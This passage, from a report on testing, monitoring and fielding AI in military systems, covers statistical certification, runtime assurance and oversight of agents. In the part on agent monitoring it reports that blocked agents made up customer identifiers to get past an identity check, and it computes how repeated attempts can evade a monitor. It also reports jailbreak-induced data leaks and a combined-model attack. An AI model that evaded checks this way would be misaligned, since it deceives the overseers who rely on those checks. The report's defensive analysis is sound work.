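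A second demonstration measured whether models would reveal private email addresses when prompts included random mixtures of instructions meant to break their safety training. Sampling one answer per prompt suggested that Qwen-3, a model with 4 billion parameters, protected the address 94% to 99% of the time. Chaudhary and colleagues then used a verifier that calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe answer to each prompt, taking into account every answer the model could generate. Averaged over ten sets of prompts, the bounds were 52% and 76%, so the average chance of a leak was at least 24%. The results differ because sampling covers only the way the software normally picks tokens, while the verifier covers the model's full range of possible outputs. The sampling result may matter more to an operator who can fix the software settings, and the verifier's bounds to one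 who expects an attacker to change those settings or ask repeatedly.

The method works on models of any size and doesn't need access to their parameters. It can handle conversations, for example by drawing a chain of three related questions and counting the whole conversation as one trial. A defence ministry could apply it by writing a program that generates thousands of orders with varied units, terrain and weather. The certificate would cover only orders drawn from that program, so someone would still have to show that real commanders write similar ones.

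Lumos guarantees independent samples only if every trial starts from the same state and the tools keep no memory between trials. Testers can meet this condition by wiping an agent's memory before each trial, but they then certify a freshly reset agent, while a headquarters may be using one that has accumulated notes for a month. The bound also depends on the program that grades the answers. If that program misses one in five harmful answers, a bound of 1 in 1,000 on detected harmful answers becomes 1 in 800 for all harmful answers.

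### Randomised smoothing

Statistical methods can also certify the answer to a single image. In randomised smoothing, the developer adds random noise to every pixel, records the recogniser's label, repeats this many times, and reports the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If the winning label has a probability of at least p under this noise, no change to the image smaller than

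R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can make another label win. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. This version of the formula treats all the other labels together as one rival. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image hardly changes the collection of noisy copies. Altering the image by a distance d moves the centre of the noise by d, and if d is small compared with σ, the old and new collections largely overlap. In the worst case, the winning label's probability falls from p to

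Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The argument does not use the recogniser's internal structure, so it works for networks far too large for the verifiers that prove local robustness.

R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a distance of 1.16 allows a change of about three shades out of 255 in every pixel, or a change from black to white in a single pixel. Fog that brightened the whole image by 30 shades would move it by nearly 12, about ten times that distance. Like other proofs of local robustness, the certificate covers only small alterations and can apply to a wrong label.

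Nobody knows p exactly, so testers bound it with the formula for clean runs. If 299 noisy copies all get the same label, testers can say with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. They need about 690 copies to claim the same bound with 99.9% confidence. Increasing the number of unanimous copies tenfold, to 3,000, raises the 95% bound on p to 0.999 but increases the radius R by only a third, to about 1.55.

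The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the armed force has to use the vote in the field too. That means running the network hundreds of times per image, which may take too long on a drone's processor. The noise also reduces accuracy. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but at σ = 0.5 the noise is strong enough to hide a small vehicle, and the recogniser may then mislabel it or fail to produce a clear winner.

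### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction keeps the original recogniser but lets it give more than one label when it is uncertain. It is designed to produce a list that contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The tester starts with a calibration set of 999 labelled images that were not used in training. For each image, the tester calculates a score for how poorly the recogniser did on the true label, for example 1 minus the confidence it gave that label. The tester sorts the 999 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 950th as the threshold. For a new image, the list contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

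Suppose the threshold is 0.8, so the list includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the recogniser gives "missile" 0.55, "truck" 0.35 and "tank" 0.10, the list is "missile or truck". If it gives "missile" 0.97, the list contains only "missile".

The 95% comes from ranking the scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The list contains the true label if that score falls in the first 950 places, which has a probability of 950/1,000, or 95%. This holds even if the recogniser is inaccurate or its confidence is poorly calibrated, but a poor recogniser produces long lists, and a useless one may list nearly every label.

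The guarantee is an average over cases like the calibration set. Imagine that 90% of the images show vehicles in the open and 10% show vehicles partly hidden under trees. The lists could contain the right label for 99.5% of the first group and only 54.5% of the second, and the average would still be 95%:

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 54.5% = 95%

An armed force might care most about the hidden vehicles. It can calibrate each group separately, but it needs at least 19 images per group to get a 95% threshold, and many more to get a stable one. Even with 999 images, an unlucky calibration set can give a threshold that is slightly too low. The true coverage for a particular set usually lies between about 93.6% and 96.3%.

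A list with one label isn't necessarily 95% reliable either. If half the lists contained every possible label, they would always include the correct one, so the single-label lists could be wrong 10% of the time and the overall reliability would still be 95%. An officer who acted only on single-label lists would then face an error rate of 10%, twice the 5% that the certificate seems to imply.

The counting argument fails when conditions change, because new images no longer come from the same source as the calibration set. The Air Force recogniser stayed confident after its view changed, so with a threshold set on oblique images, many of its lists for the overhead images would probably have contained a single, wrong label. If testers know how much more common each kind of image has become, they can restore the guarantee by giving those calibration images more weight. They can't do this for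 a kind of image that the calibration set doesn't contain. If 10% of new images are of such a kind, the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 85.5%, and the lists don't show which images those are.

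## Monitoring and constraining a system while it runs

A runtime monitor responds to the conditions a system actually meets in use, including ones that no tester thought of, whereas tests and samples only show how it behaves in conditions chosen beforehand. In the most common design, called runtime assurance, an unverified controller, such as a learned model, proposes an action, and a monitor predicts whether the system could still recover after taking it. If it couldn't, a simpler, verified controller takes over.

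### From proposed action to fallback

Suppose a learned model flies a small drone towards a boundary that the drone must not cross. If the drone's speed is v and its brakes can slow it at a rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. It can therefore still recover as long as its distance d from the boundary satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks once a second. When the drone is 65 metres from the boundary, the model outputs a command to hold speed. This would leave the drone 45 metres away at the next check, so the monitor allows it. A second later the model outputs the same command, which would leave only 25 metres. The monitor rejects it, the fallback controller brakes, and the drone stops 5 metres short of the boundary.

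*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the general rule in two lines:

action = proposed action, if the predicted next state is recoverable

action = fallback action, otherwise

If the drone starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which braking works, every command that passes the check leads to another recoverable state. Braking therefore still works when a command fails the check. The argument holds whatever the learned model proposes, so engineers can retrain the model without verifying the monitor again.

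The monitor has to predict what the system will do next, because a system can be within every limit and already be unable to avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can't stop in time.

Few vehicles have a stopping rule as simple as the drone's. For an aircraft, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre and check that the path stays within the limits and ends somewhere the aircraft can remain, such as a circle in clear air. The simulation becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such checks can replace advance verification of the fallback controller, which could then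 itself be a neural network.

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on its F-16s since 2014 through the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with the pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

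### What the guarantee depends on

The monitor needs correct sensor readings, enough time to act and a fallback that works as expected. If the drone's position estimate is wrong by 10 metres, it may start braking at 35 metres instead of 45 and stop 5 metres past the boundary. A half-second delay before the brakes respond has the same effect, because the drone covers 10 metres in that time. So does a fault that reduces braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, which raises the stopping distance to 50 metres. To allow for all three, with a delay t and a position error e, the monitor needs

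d ≥ v²/(2a) + vt + e = 50 + 10 + 10 = 70 metres

The larger margin makes the drone safer but keeps it out of airspace that it could usually have used.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, turns these conditions into requirements for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM is an organisation that publishes technical standards. Under F3269, designers must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The fallback may use only data that has passed validity checks, and it must be ready when the monitor selects it. The standard also defines coverage, the set of conditions in which the guarantee applies:

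coverage = (conditions some monitor can judge) ∩ (conditions some fallback can handle)

The symbol ∩ means that a condition must belong to both sets. In *ASTM F3269*, which describes the standard's revision, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that designers must either fill any gap with a new monitor or fallback, or prohibit operation there. Auto GCAS has such a gap because it must not start its manoeuvre when the aircraft is flying too slowly to complete it.

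A runtime guarantee covers only what the monitor checks. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most work in the field protects the vehicle, for example from collisions, rather than the mission. A drone could stay inside its boundary and avoid every hill while its recogniser mistook trucks for missiles. To catch that error, a monitor would need a rule for telling trucks from missiles, and nobody knows how to specify one.

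### Flight tests on the X-62A

The US Air Force has tested learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that engineers installed AI in the jet in late 2022 but left its older system of "safety trips" unchanged. That system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", and then slowly improve.

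In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. It also reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to FlightGlobal, the safety pilots never had to intervene in the dogfight trials.

The trials are good evidence that the safety trips let engineers fly unproven software without unusual danger. Gray said that no test carried more risk than a normal F-16 flight. The trials provide much less evidence about how reliable the AI was. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed intervention, the formula for clean runs would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of such flights would need it. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not repeatedly test the same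 system.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler monitor that they tested on the same jet in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly to the fallback, it blends two commands:

action = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, with λ = exp(−βh)

Here h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the recoverable states, and β sets how sharply the monitor takes over. At the edge, h is zero and the fallback has full control. When βh is 0.7, each command has about half the weight, and when βh is 3, the fallback has 5%. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn.

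Over five flights, a human pilot tried to cross altitude limits and a boundary on the map, and the monitor kept the aircraft inside them. But when the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the engineers had used a simplified model of how the jet responds to commands. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as the monitor counteracted the pilot's commands. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 test points as successes, and Singletary runs a company that develops such monitors, so independent tests would be useful.

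The monitor's logic doesn't depend on who proposes the command, but evidence from a human pilot may not carry over fully to an AI, which could push against the limits in ways a test pilot would not try. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a simulated X-62A, and a related monitor kept the aircraft within its limits after the researchers tuned the settings. Tests of AI on the real jet have continued. Army Recognition reports that in February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced flights in which an AI agent practised evading missiles. The X-62A always carries a safety pilot, but most uncrewed aircraft would have no such backup.

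### Fallbacks for munitions and jammed aircraft

Hobbs and colleagues list states in which a vehicle can safely remain. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. A missile can't do any of these for long, if at all. Depending on its design, it might turn towards empty ground, disarm its warhead or destroy itself in the air, but each option can still drop debris or fuel on someone.

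These options also run out as the missile approaches its target. Suppose a missile flies at 250 metres per second and can turn with a sideways acceleration of 50 metres per second squared, about five times gravity. Its tightest turn has a radius of

v²/a = 250²/50 = 1,250 metres

A missile flying at 250 metres per second must start turning 1,000 metres from its target, or four seconds before impact, to pass 500 metres to one side. If the monitor needs one second to detect a problem and a human needs ten to decide, the problem must be visible at least 15 seconds before impact, when the missile is 3,750 metres away. The missile's camera may not show a civilian bus clearly from that distance, and by the time it does, the missile may be too close to turn away.

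A jammed aircraft can keep flying, but it may lose both its satellite position and its link to the operator. It needs to know its position to fly home. If it instead circles by holding a steady turn, it drifts with the wind. In a wind of 10 metres per second, it moves 6 kilometres in ten minutes, which could take it over a border. It may need a second way of finding its position, such as matching the ground below to a stored map, but an enemy may try to disrupt that too.

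F3269 forbids operation in conditions where the system has no fallback. A civil operator can usually stay on the ground, but an armed force that grounded its drones whenever an enemy jammed them would let that enemy decide when they fly. An enemy who learned that a drone turns back when its monitor raises an alarm could also try to trigger the alarm on purpose. For some systems, stopping is itself dangerous. If a ship's defensive gun stops firing because its monitor raises an alarm, an incoming missile may hit the ship.

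### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can compare speed and position with limits, but a monitor for an image recogniser has to measure whether a picture resembles those the recogniser was trained on. Ordinary code can check for some warning signs, such as an unusual camera angle. F3269 requires similar checks on incoming data. For example, a compass heading of 400 degrees is invalid, and a position that jumps two kilometres in a second is inconsistent with any plausible airspeed. But an attacker who feeds in false positions that drift slowly could pass both checks.

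Statistical detectors look for less obvious differences. A common type uses the network's own features, the values that its later layers calculate from a picture. For each feature i, the developers record the average μᵢ and the standard deviation σᵢ over the training images. The detector then scores a new image with features zᵢ:

S = Σᵢ ((zᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²

If 100 independent features each follow a bell curve, familiar images score about 100 on average and only 1% score above 136, so the developers might set the alarm at 136. An overhead view that shifted every feature by one standard deviation would score about 200 and nearly always trigger the alarm. An image with a single feature shifted by five standard deviations would score only about 125, and the detector would usually miss it.

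The detector can also miss a change that doesn't affect the network's features. If no feature responds to camouflage netting, the score stays the same even when netting hides the launcher. Conversely, a new lens might change the features enough to set off the alarm even though the recogniser still labels every image correctly.

Developers can measure how often a detector catches the kinds of unfamiliar image they have collected, but that rate may not hold for other kinds. An attacker with access to the detector can also use gradient attacks to find an image that fools the recogniser and keeps S low.

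### False alarms

A monitor that is right 99% of the time can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is a failure, and the monitor catches 99% of failures but flags 1% of sound actions. The table shows the result for a million actions.

| | Failures | Sound actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 |

The monitor raises about 101 false alarms for each failure it catches. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and an officer spends two minutes on each alarm, the officer works for more than three hours a day to find one failure. If each alarm instead triggers a fallback automatically, the system needlessly interrupts its mission about 100 times a day.

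For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Developers could raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor would then miss more failures. They could also require two monitors to agree. If the monitors made independent mistakes, their combined false-alarm rate would be 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, and they would still catch 98% of failures. Two monitors that use the same camera would probably make many of the same mistakes, for example in fog.

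The same monitor is much more useful when failures are common. If an enemy attack raised the failure rate to 1 in 100, half of the monitor's alarms would be real. But by then, the officers might have spent months learning that its alarms are almost always false.

The developers of Auto GCAS tried to avoid false alarms. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The requirements therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained in which the aircraft could still recover. By then, an alert pilot would already have pulled up. A monitor on lift doors can be much more sensitive,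 because a false alarm only makes someone wait or take the stairs.

### Checking an agent's actions

An agent acts by writing tool calls, short structured requests that name a tool and the details to pass to it. Ordinary software can check each call against a list of rules before it runs, and block, log or redirect any call that breaks one. The rule that reassigning a screening unit requires the commander's approval works this way. Rules can also cover sequences of calls. To enforce "no strike request without a completed civilian-harm check on the same target", the software records completed checks and looks up the target whenever the agent requests a strike. Someone still has to translate the commander's wishes into such rules correctly.

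Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. One system in their survey, AgentSpec, checks each rule in milliseconds and prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents.

Another system, ProbGuard, estimates the chance that an agent will reach an unsafe state, based on how often the agent moved from one kind of state to another in past runs. For example, a household robot that has turned on a stove might leave the room 20% of the time, and fail to turn the stove off in half of those cases. The chance of an unattended stove is then 10% as soon as the robot turns it on, and a monitor with a 5% threshold would raise a warning at that point. In a study of household agents, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, while the agents still completed 80.4% of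 their tasks. The method needs records of earlier runs in similar conditions.

A second study, by Dantas and colleagues, shows why blocking unsafe actions may not be enough. It tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, a gap the researchers call the verifier tax. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as making up customer identifiers to get past an identity check. The monitor often blocked these too, and the agents got stuck trying new ones.

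An agent that keeps trying will eventually find a gap. If each unsafe attempt has a 6% chance of getting past the monitor, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 succeeds is

1 − 0.94^12 ≈ 52%

The drone at the start of this section doesn't have this problem because a different controller takes over when the monitor rejects a command, whereas after a blocked tool call, the same agent usually chooses the next action. Dantas and colleagues suggest that being blocked may also put the agent in a situation it rarely met in training, where it is more likely to make further mistakes, but no study in their survey tested this.

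A better fallback may reduce the loss in task success that comes from enforcing rules. Agent-C, another system in the survey, steers the model towards a permitted tool call while the model is still writing the call. With GPT-5, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. A command-and-control system might similarly offer the agent another unit it may move, instead of only refusing to let it move the screening force.

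Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of both the household result and the verifier tax as "Very Low", the lowest of four grades, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each result comes from a single study in a narrow setting. The two models in the τ-bench study were also small and might have completed few tasks safely and correctly even without a monitor, so the 5% figure alone doesn't show how much blocking reduces performance. Benchmark results in other settings show a similar gap between blocking bad actions and completing tasks safely, but on one benchmark an agent designed for safety narrowed it considerably.

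### The human supervisor

Armed forces often rely on a person to catch what the software misses. That person acts as another monitor, and must be aware of the problem and have the authority and time to intervene. In the 2016 F-16 incident, the student's instructor watched the dive from another aircraft and radioed three orders to recover. The instructor knew what was happening but couldn't control the jet, and the student flying it was unconscious. Auto GCAS pulled the jet up at about the moment of the third call.

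Test teams can plan for a human to take over if a learned system fails. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. The plan left extra space between them so that a safety pilot would have room to recover if the network broke a limit. The pilot would watch for that one kind of failure throughout the test.

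An officer who supervises planning agents has a harder job. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee oversight. An operator has more trouble predicting an agent whose reasoning is hard to follow and whose behaviour changes as it gathers memories. When agents delegate to other agents, the operator has more to watch and less time to step in. If an officer receives 60 recommendations an hour and needs five minutes to check each one properly, the officer can check only 12. The other 48 wait or go through without a proper check, even if the rules say that a human approves every one.

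People may also trust a system too much. Hobbs and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, then quickly lose trust once it makes mistakes. An officer could therefore rely too heavily on a new agent and later ignore its good advice. Approval records may not reveal the over-reliance. If 99% of an agent's recommendations are sound, an officer who approves them all unread makes the right decision 99% of the time, and may look as competent as a colleague who checks carefully.

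Richard and colleagues identify rubber-stamp approval as a danger but don't assess how to test for it. Such tests need experiments with people and a stable measure of how often the agent is right, because without that measure nobody can tell whether an officer trusts it too much. One practical test is to plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the officer rejects. An officer who rejects 18 of 20 is reading them. But officers who know that an exercise contains planted errors may check more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

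## Combining the evidence in a decision to field a military system

An armed force has to combine several kinds of evidence when it decides whether to field a system. Suppose the system is a reconnaissance drone that flies itself, looks for missile launchers and reports them to headquarters. Its developers might make four claims about it.

| Claim | Evidence | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
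| The drone will stay inside a set boundary | A runtime monitor with a tested fallback | The position readings are right and the fallback works under jamming |
| The recogniser mislabels fewer than 1 image in 1,000 | 3,000 independent trials without an error | The mission's images resemble those in the trials |
| Small pixel changes will not alter the labels of certain photographs | A formal proof | Rounding in the deployed program does not break the property |
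| An analyst will catch most wrong reports | An exercise with planted errors | The analyst has as much time in war as in the exercise |

The drone could fail even if all the evidence in the middle column is sound, for example because the trials took place in summer and the mission takes place in snow. Engineers therefore set out their reasoning in an assurance case, which Kapusta and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. A claim is something that must hold, and the evidence is what testers have observed or proved. The argument is the reasoning for why evidence gathered under one set of conditions supports a claim about the system in use. In this example, the argument depends on the right-hand column.

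### Why the argument is the weak part

Other people can check a proof or repeat a test, but they can't do either with a judgement that a future war will resemble past trials. If a claim depends on four such judgements, and an assessor is 90% sure of each, the chance that all four are right is about 66%, assuming they are independent. More trials of the same kind would not raise that figure.

Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak point in assurance cases for agents. They warn that a test programme can meet every procedural requirement without justifying the inference from behaviour in tests to behaviour in the field.

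Specialists can also miss risks that span their fields. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks a robot for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot, although neither has asked whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make it move dangerously. An assurance case that covers the whole robot should reveal that this evidence is missing. But the developers who write the case usually want approval, so someone else needs to check it for gaps.

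A single maturity score makes gaps in the evidence harder to see. The Pentagon has long rated technologies from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model could reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose separate minimum standards for the system's alignment with commanders' aims, test evidence, governance, data and users, so that good test results could not make up for untrained operators. Someone would still have to set each minimum, and Browne and Bailey acknowledge that for alignment this is partly a value judgement.

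### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from US, UK and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They examined each practice for what testers assume about the system, identified eight assumptions, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

| What testers assume | How an agent can undermine it |
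|---|---|
| They can sort relevant behaviour into classes | It puts together actions that nobody listed |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to query |
| The system's connections are fixed | It gains new tools and partner agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so early differences spread |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour |
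| The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Tested parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents exchange messages that no tester wrote |
| A person can supervise the system | It may produce more than a person can check |

An ordinary political decision can break the assumption that connections stay fixed. Suppose a country joins a coalition and links its national planning agent to the shared system. That single connection adds an agent with its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. The list of connected systems that testers approved is now out of date, and so is the record of which nation is responsible for which decisions.

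Testing the parts separately can also miss a fault that arises only when agents work together. Suppose one agent plans supplies and another plans strikes. Each plan makes sense by itself, but the supply plan has a brigade south of a river at noon and the strike plan has it north of the river. The contradiction appears only when a coordinating agent merges the plans. Staff officers might have noticed it when they discussed their plans with each other, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

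In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The percentages don't carry over to a military planning team, because the experiment tested a deliberate attack on a pair of models. But it shows that approving each model separately doesn't guarantee that the combination is safe.

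In their review, Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses by comparing the properties of agents with published descriptions of test methods, without testing any agents. They also conducted about a dozen interviews with people they chose through personal contacts. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The findings are therefore good reasons to question an assurance case, but they don't show how often established tests produce wrong results.

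### Ten narrower claims

Published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control", so Richard and colleagues derived ten narrower claims from the first seven assumptions. The table summarises the methods they found for each claim and the main gap in each case.

| Narrower claim | Available or emerging method | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trusted only for a stated role and context | Sample scenarios from a declared operating envelope | Enemies create conditions that are hard to list |
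| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if its result looks acceptable | Check the recorded steps | No dependable judge of open-ended reasoning |
| High-consequence actions pass a rule check first | Check tool calls with ordinary software | Mission goals are too vague to turn into rules |
| Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Measure a baseline with repeated runs | No agreed threshold for action |
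| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replay runs and alter memory entries | No standard test for unwanted drift |
| Corrections reach everything that relied on a mistake, in time | Trace links between stored records | Copies may spread faster than repairs |
| Evidence about single agents is re-established for the team | Rerun scenarios with different team structures | No common method for attacking whole teams |
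| Testers can observe and test messages between agents | Corrupt messages and follow the effects | Structured formats for delegation are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a team's failure to its origin | Plant known faults and track them | Checks can miss well-formed but false content |
| Testers can detect new group behaviour | Monitor changes in how agents coordinate | Warning thresholds lack validation |

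The rule check is the closest to being usable now, because ordinary software can enforce a precise rule regardless of the agent's reasons. Testers can also run an agent repeatedly, record its steps and limit it to a stated role. Richard and colleagues consider these four claims recoverable, but only once the methods mature. Many of the methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them for command and control.

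The claims about teams of agents are further from being established, partly because testers must first measure normal variation. According to one study in the review, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs. A tester who saw one team do better than another might only be seeing that variation.

None of the ten claims covers human supervision, which Richard and colleagues left for later research. Armed forces commonly promise both rigorous testing and human oversight. For agents, the promise of oversight currently rests on having an operator present, and there is little evidence that the operator can control the system.

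### A system that changes while its version stays the same

Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem of ageing evidence with an agent that maintains a picture of nearby vessels for a group of warships. It keeps its memory when one watch officer relieves another, so the new officer doesn't have to start from nothing. But it stores its inferences alongside its observations without marking which is which.

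Suppose a vessel is laying mines near a fishing ground. On Monday the agent sees it moving slowly, infers that it is a fishing boat, and stores "fishing boat" in its memory. On Thursday the agent reads that entry as an established fact and sends the reconnaissance aircraft elsewhere. In the tests, which began with an empty memory, it would have sent the aircraft to check the vessel.

The model's parameters, the software and the list of tools are the same as on the day of approval. An inspector who compared version numbers would find no change and have no reason to order a new test. Conventional retesting rules work well when behaviour changes only because an engineer changes something, but here ordinary use has changed the system's behaviour.

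Freezing the memory would keep the tests relevant but remove the feature the navy wanted. Labelling each entry as an observation or an inference would help the officer tell the two apart. Correcting the entry may not be enough, because by Thursday the agent may have copied "fishing boat" into a summary, a patrol plan and a message to another agent, and each copy can still affect decisions after the original is corrected.

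### Expiry dates, owners and triggers

If a system's behaviour can change without a software update, its approval can't safely last until the next one. Richard and colleagues describe fielding as a continuing decision, in which some of the evidence comes from use, and the remaining uncertainty is accepted only until a set date, with someone responsible for it. Kapusta and colleagues similarly say that assurance depends on continued work, with new checks at regular intervals or after particular events.

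The *expiry date* deals with changes that nobody notices. If an approval lasts 60 days, the navy has to look at the agent again even when nothing seems wrong. The right period depends on how quickly memory and conditions change, and there is no established formula for it. The period also has to be longer than the testing takes. If a full set of tests takes three weeks and the agent gains an important new tool every two weeks, the results will always be for an earlier version of the system.

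*Triggers* cover changes that can't wait for that date. A new model, tool, partner agent or area of operations is an obvious trigger. An accident, a new enemy tactic or a measured change in the agent's behaviour could also be one. To detect a change in behaviour, the navy could keep a copy of the agent as testers approved it, with its original memory, and compare how it and the current version respond to the same sample of live inputs.

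The comparison needs enough runs to rule out chance. Suppose the approved copy sends an aircraft to check a doubtful vessel in 18 of 20 runs and the fielded agent does so in 14 of 20. Two identical agents that checked 80% of the time would differ by at least that much about one time in six. If the results were 90 and 70 out of 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Even then, testers would need to find out whether the agent had learned something useful about local shipping or was skipping checks it should make.

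The *owner* is the person who must act on such a result. The owner needs the authority to restrict or withdraw the agent, and must accept responsibility for what the tests leave uncertain. Otherwise the test team can report a change, the supplier can say the software is the same, and the ship's officers can keep using the agent because nobody has told them to stop.

Retesting everything after every change would be impractical, so Richard and colleagues look to other industries for ways to limit the work. Regulators can agree in advance on a narrow range of permitted changes, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices. Engineers can also screen each update to decide which earlier results still apply. Both methods work best for planned changes, so the fishing-boat entry has to rely on the expiry date and the behavioural triggers.

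### What civil aviation can and cannot offer

Civil aviation has a well-developed way of linking claims to evidence for conventional software. Engineers start with a requirement for the aircraft, such as warning the pilot before the speed falls too low. They divide it into requirements for the warning system, then for its software, and then for small pieces of code. They link each piece of code to the requirement it serves and each requirement to the tests that check it. An inspector can follow these links in both directions, and the engineers must explain any line of code that serves no requirement.

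In a learned model, the chain stops at the parameters. Engineers can trace the requirement "detect an aircraft on the runway" to a network, but not to any one of its millions of weights. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of aviation authorities that passing requirements down through a design may not fully describe learned behaviour. It also asks for evidence about the data, the training process, and performance within a declared operating domain. This evidence doesn't restore the chain, because good data and careful training still don't specify what the network will do with each input.

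Aviation standards for certifying AI are unfinished. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported that two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, had found existing aviation standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. Their joint committee, created in 2019, has been writing a new standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025 the two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The target has since slipped to 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft. The committee plans to finish supporting material and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in mid-2027.

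EASA's rules are also still in preparation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended as a response to the EU's AI Act and a basis for rules across aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules a decision on those specifications for 2027, with adaptations for particular parts of aviation running into 2028. In a separate concept paper released for comment in June 2026, EASA (2026) extended its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation in which a human may be absent during operation.

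EASA's principle that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the output would be useful to armed forces straight away. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces. By that standard, a planning agent needs much less evidence if an officer repeats all its calculations than if the officer only skims its plans.

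Military users can't simply wait for the aviation standards and copy them, because airlines can avoid conditions outside an approved operating domain, while an enemy will try to force a military system into them. Aviation's record-keeping is easier to copy. An armed force can require a record of which data, tests and model version support each claim, even when nobody can trace the claim to a model parameter.

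### Military rules and the capacity to apply them

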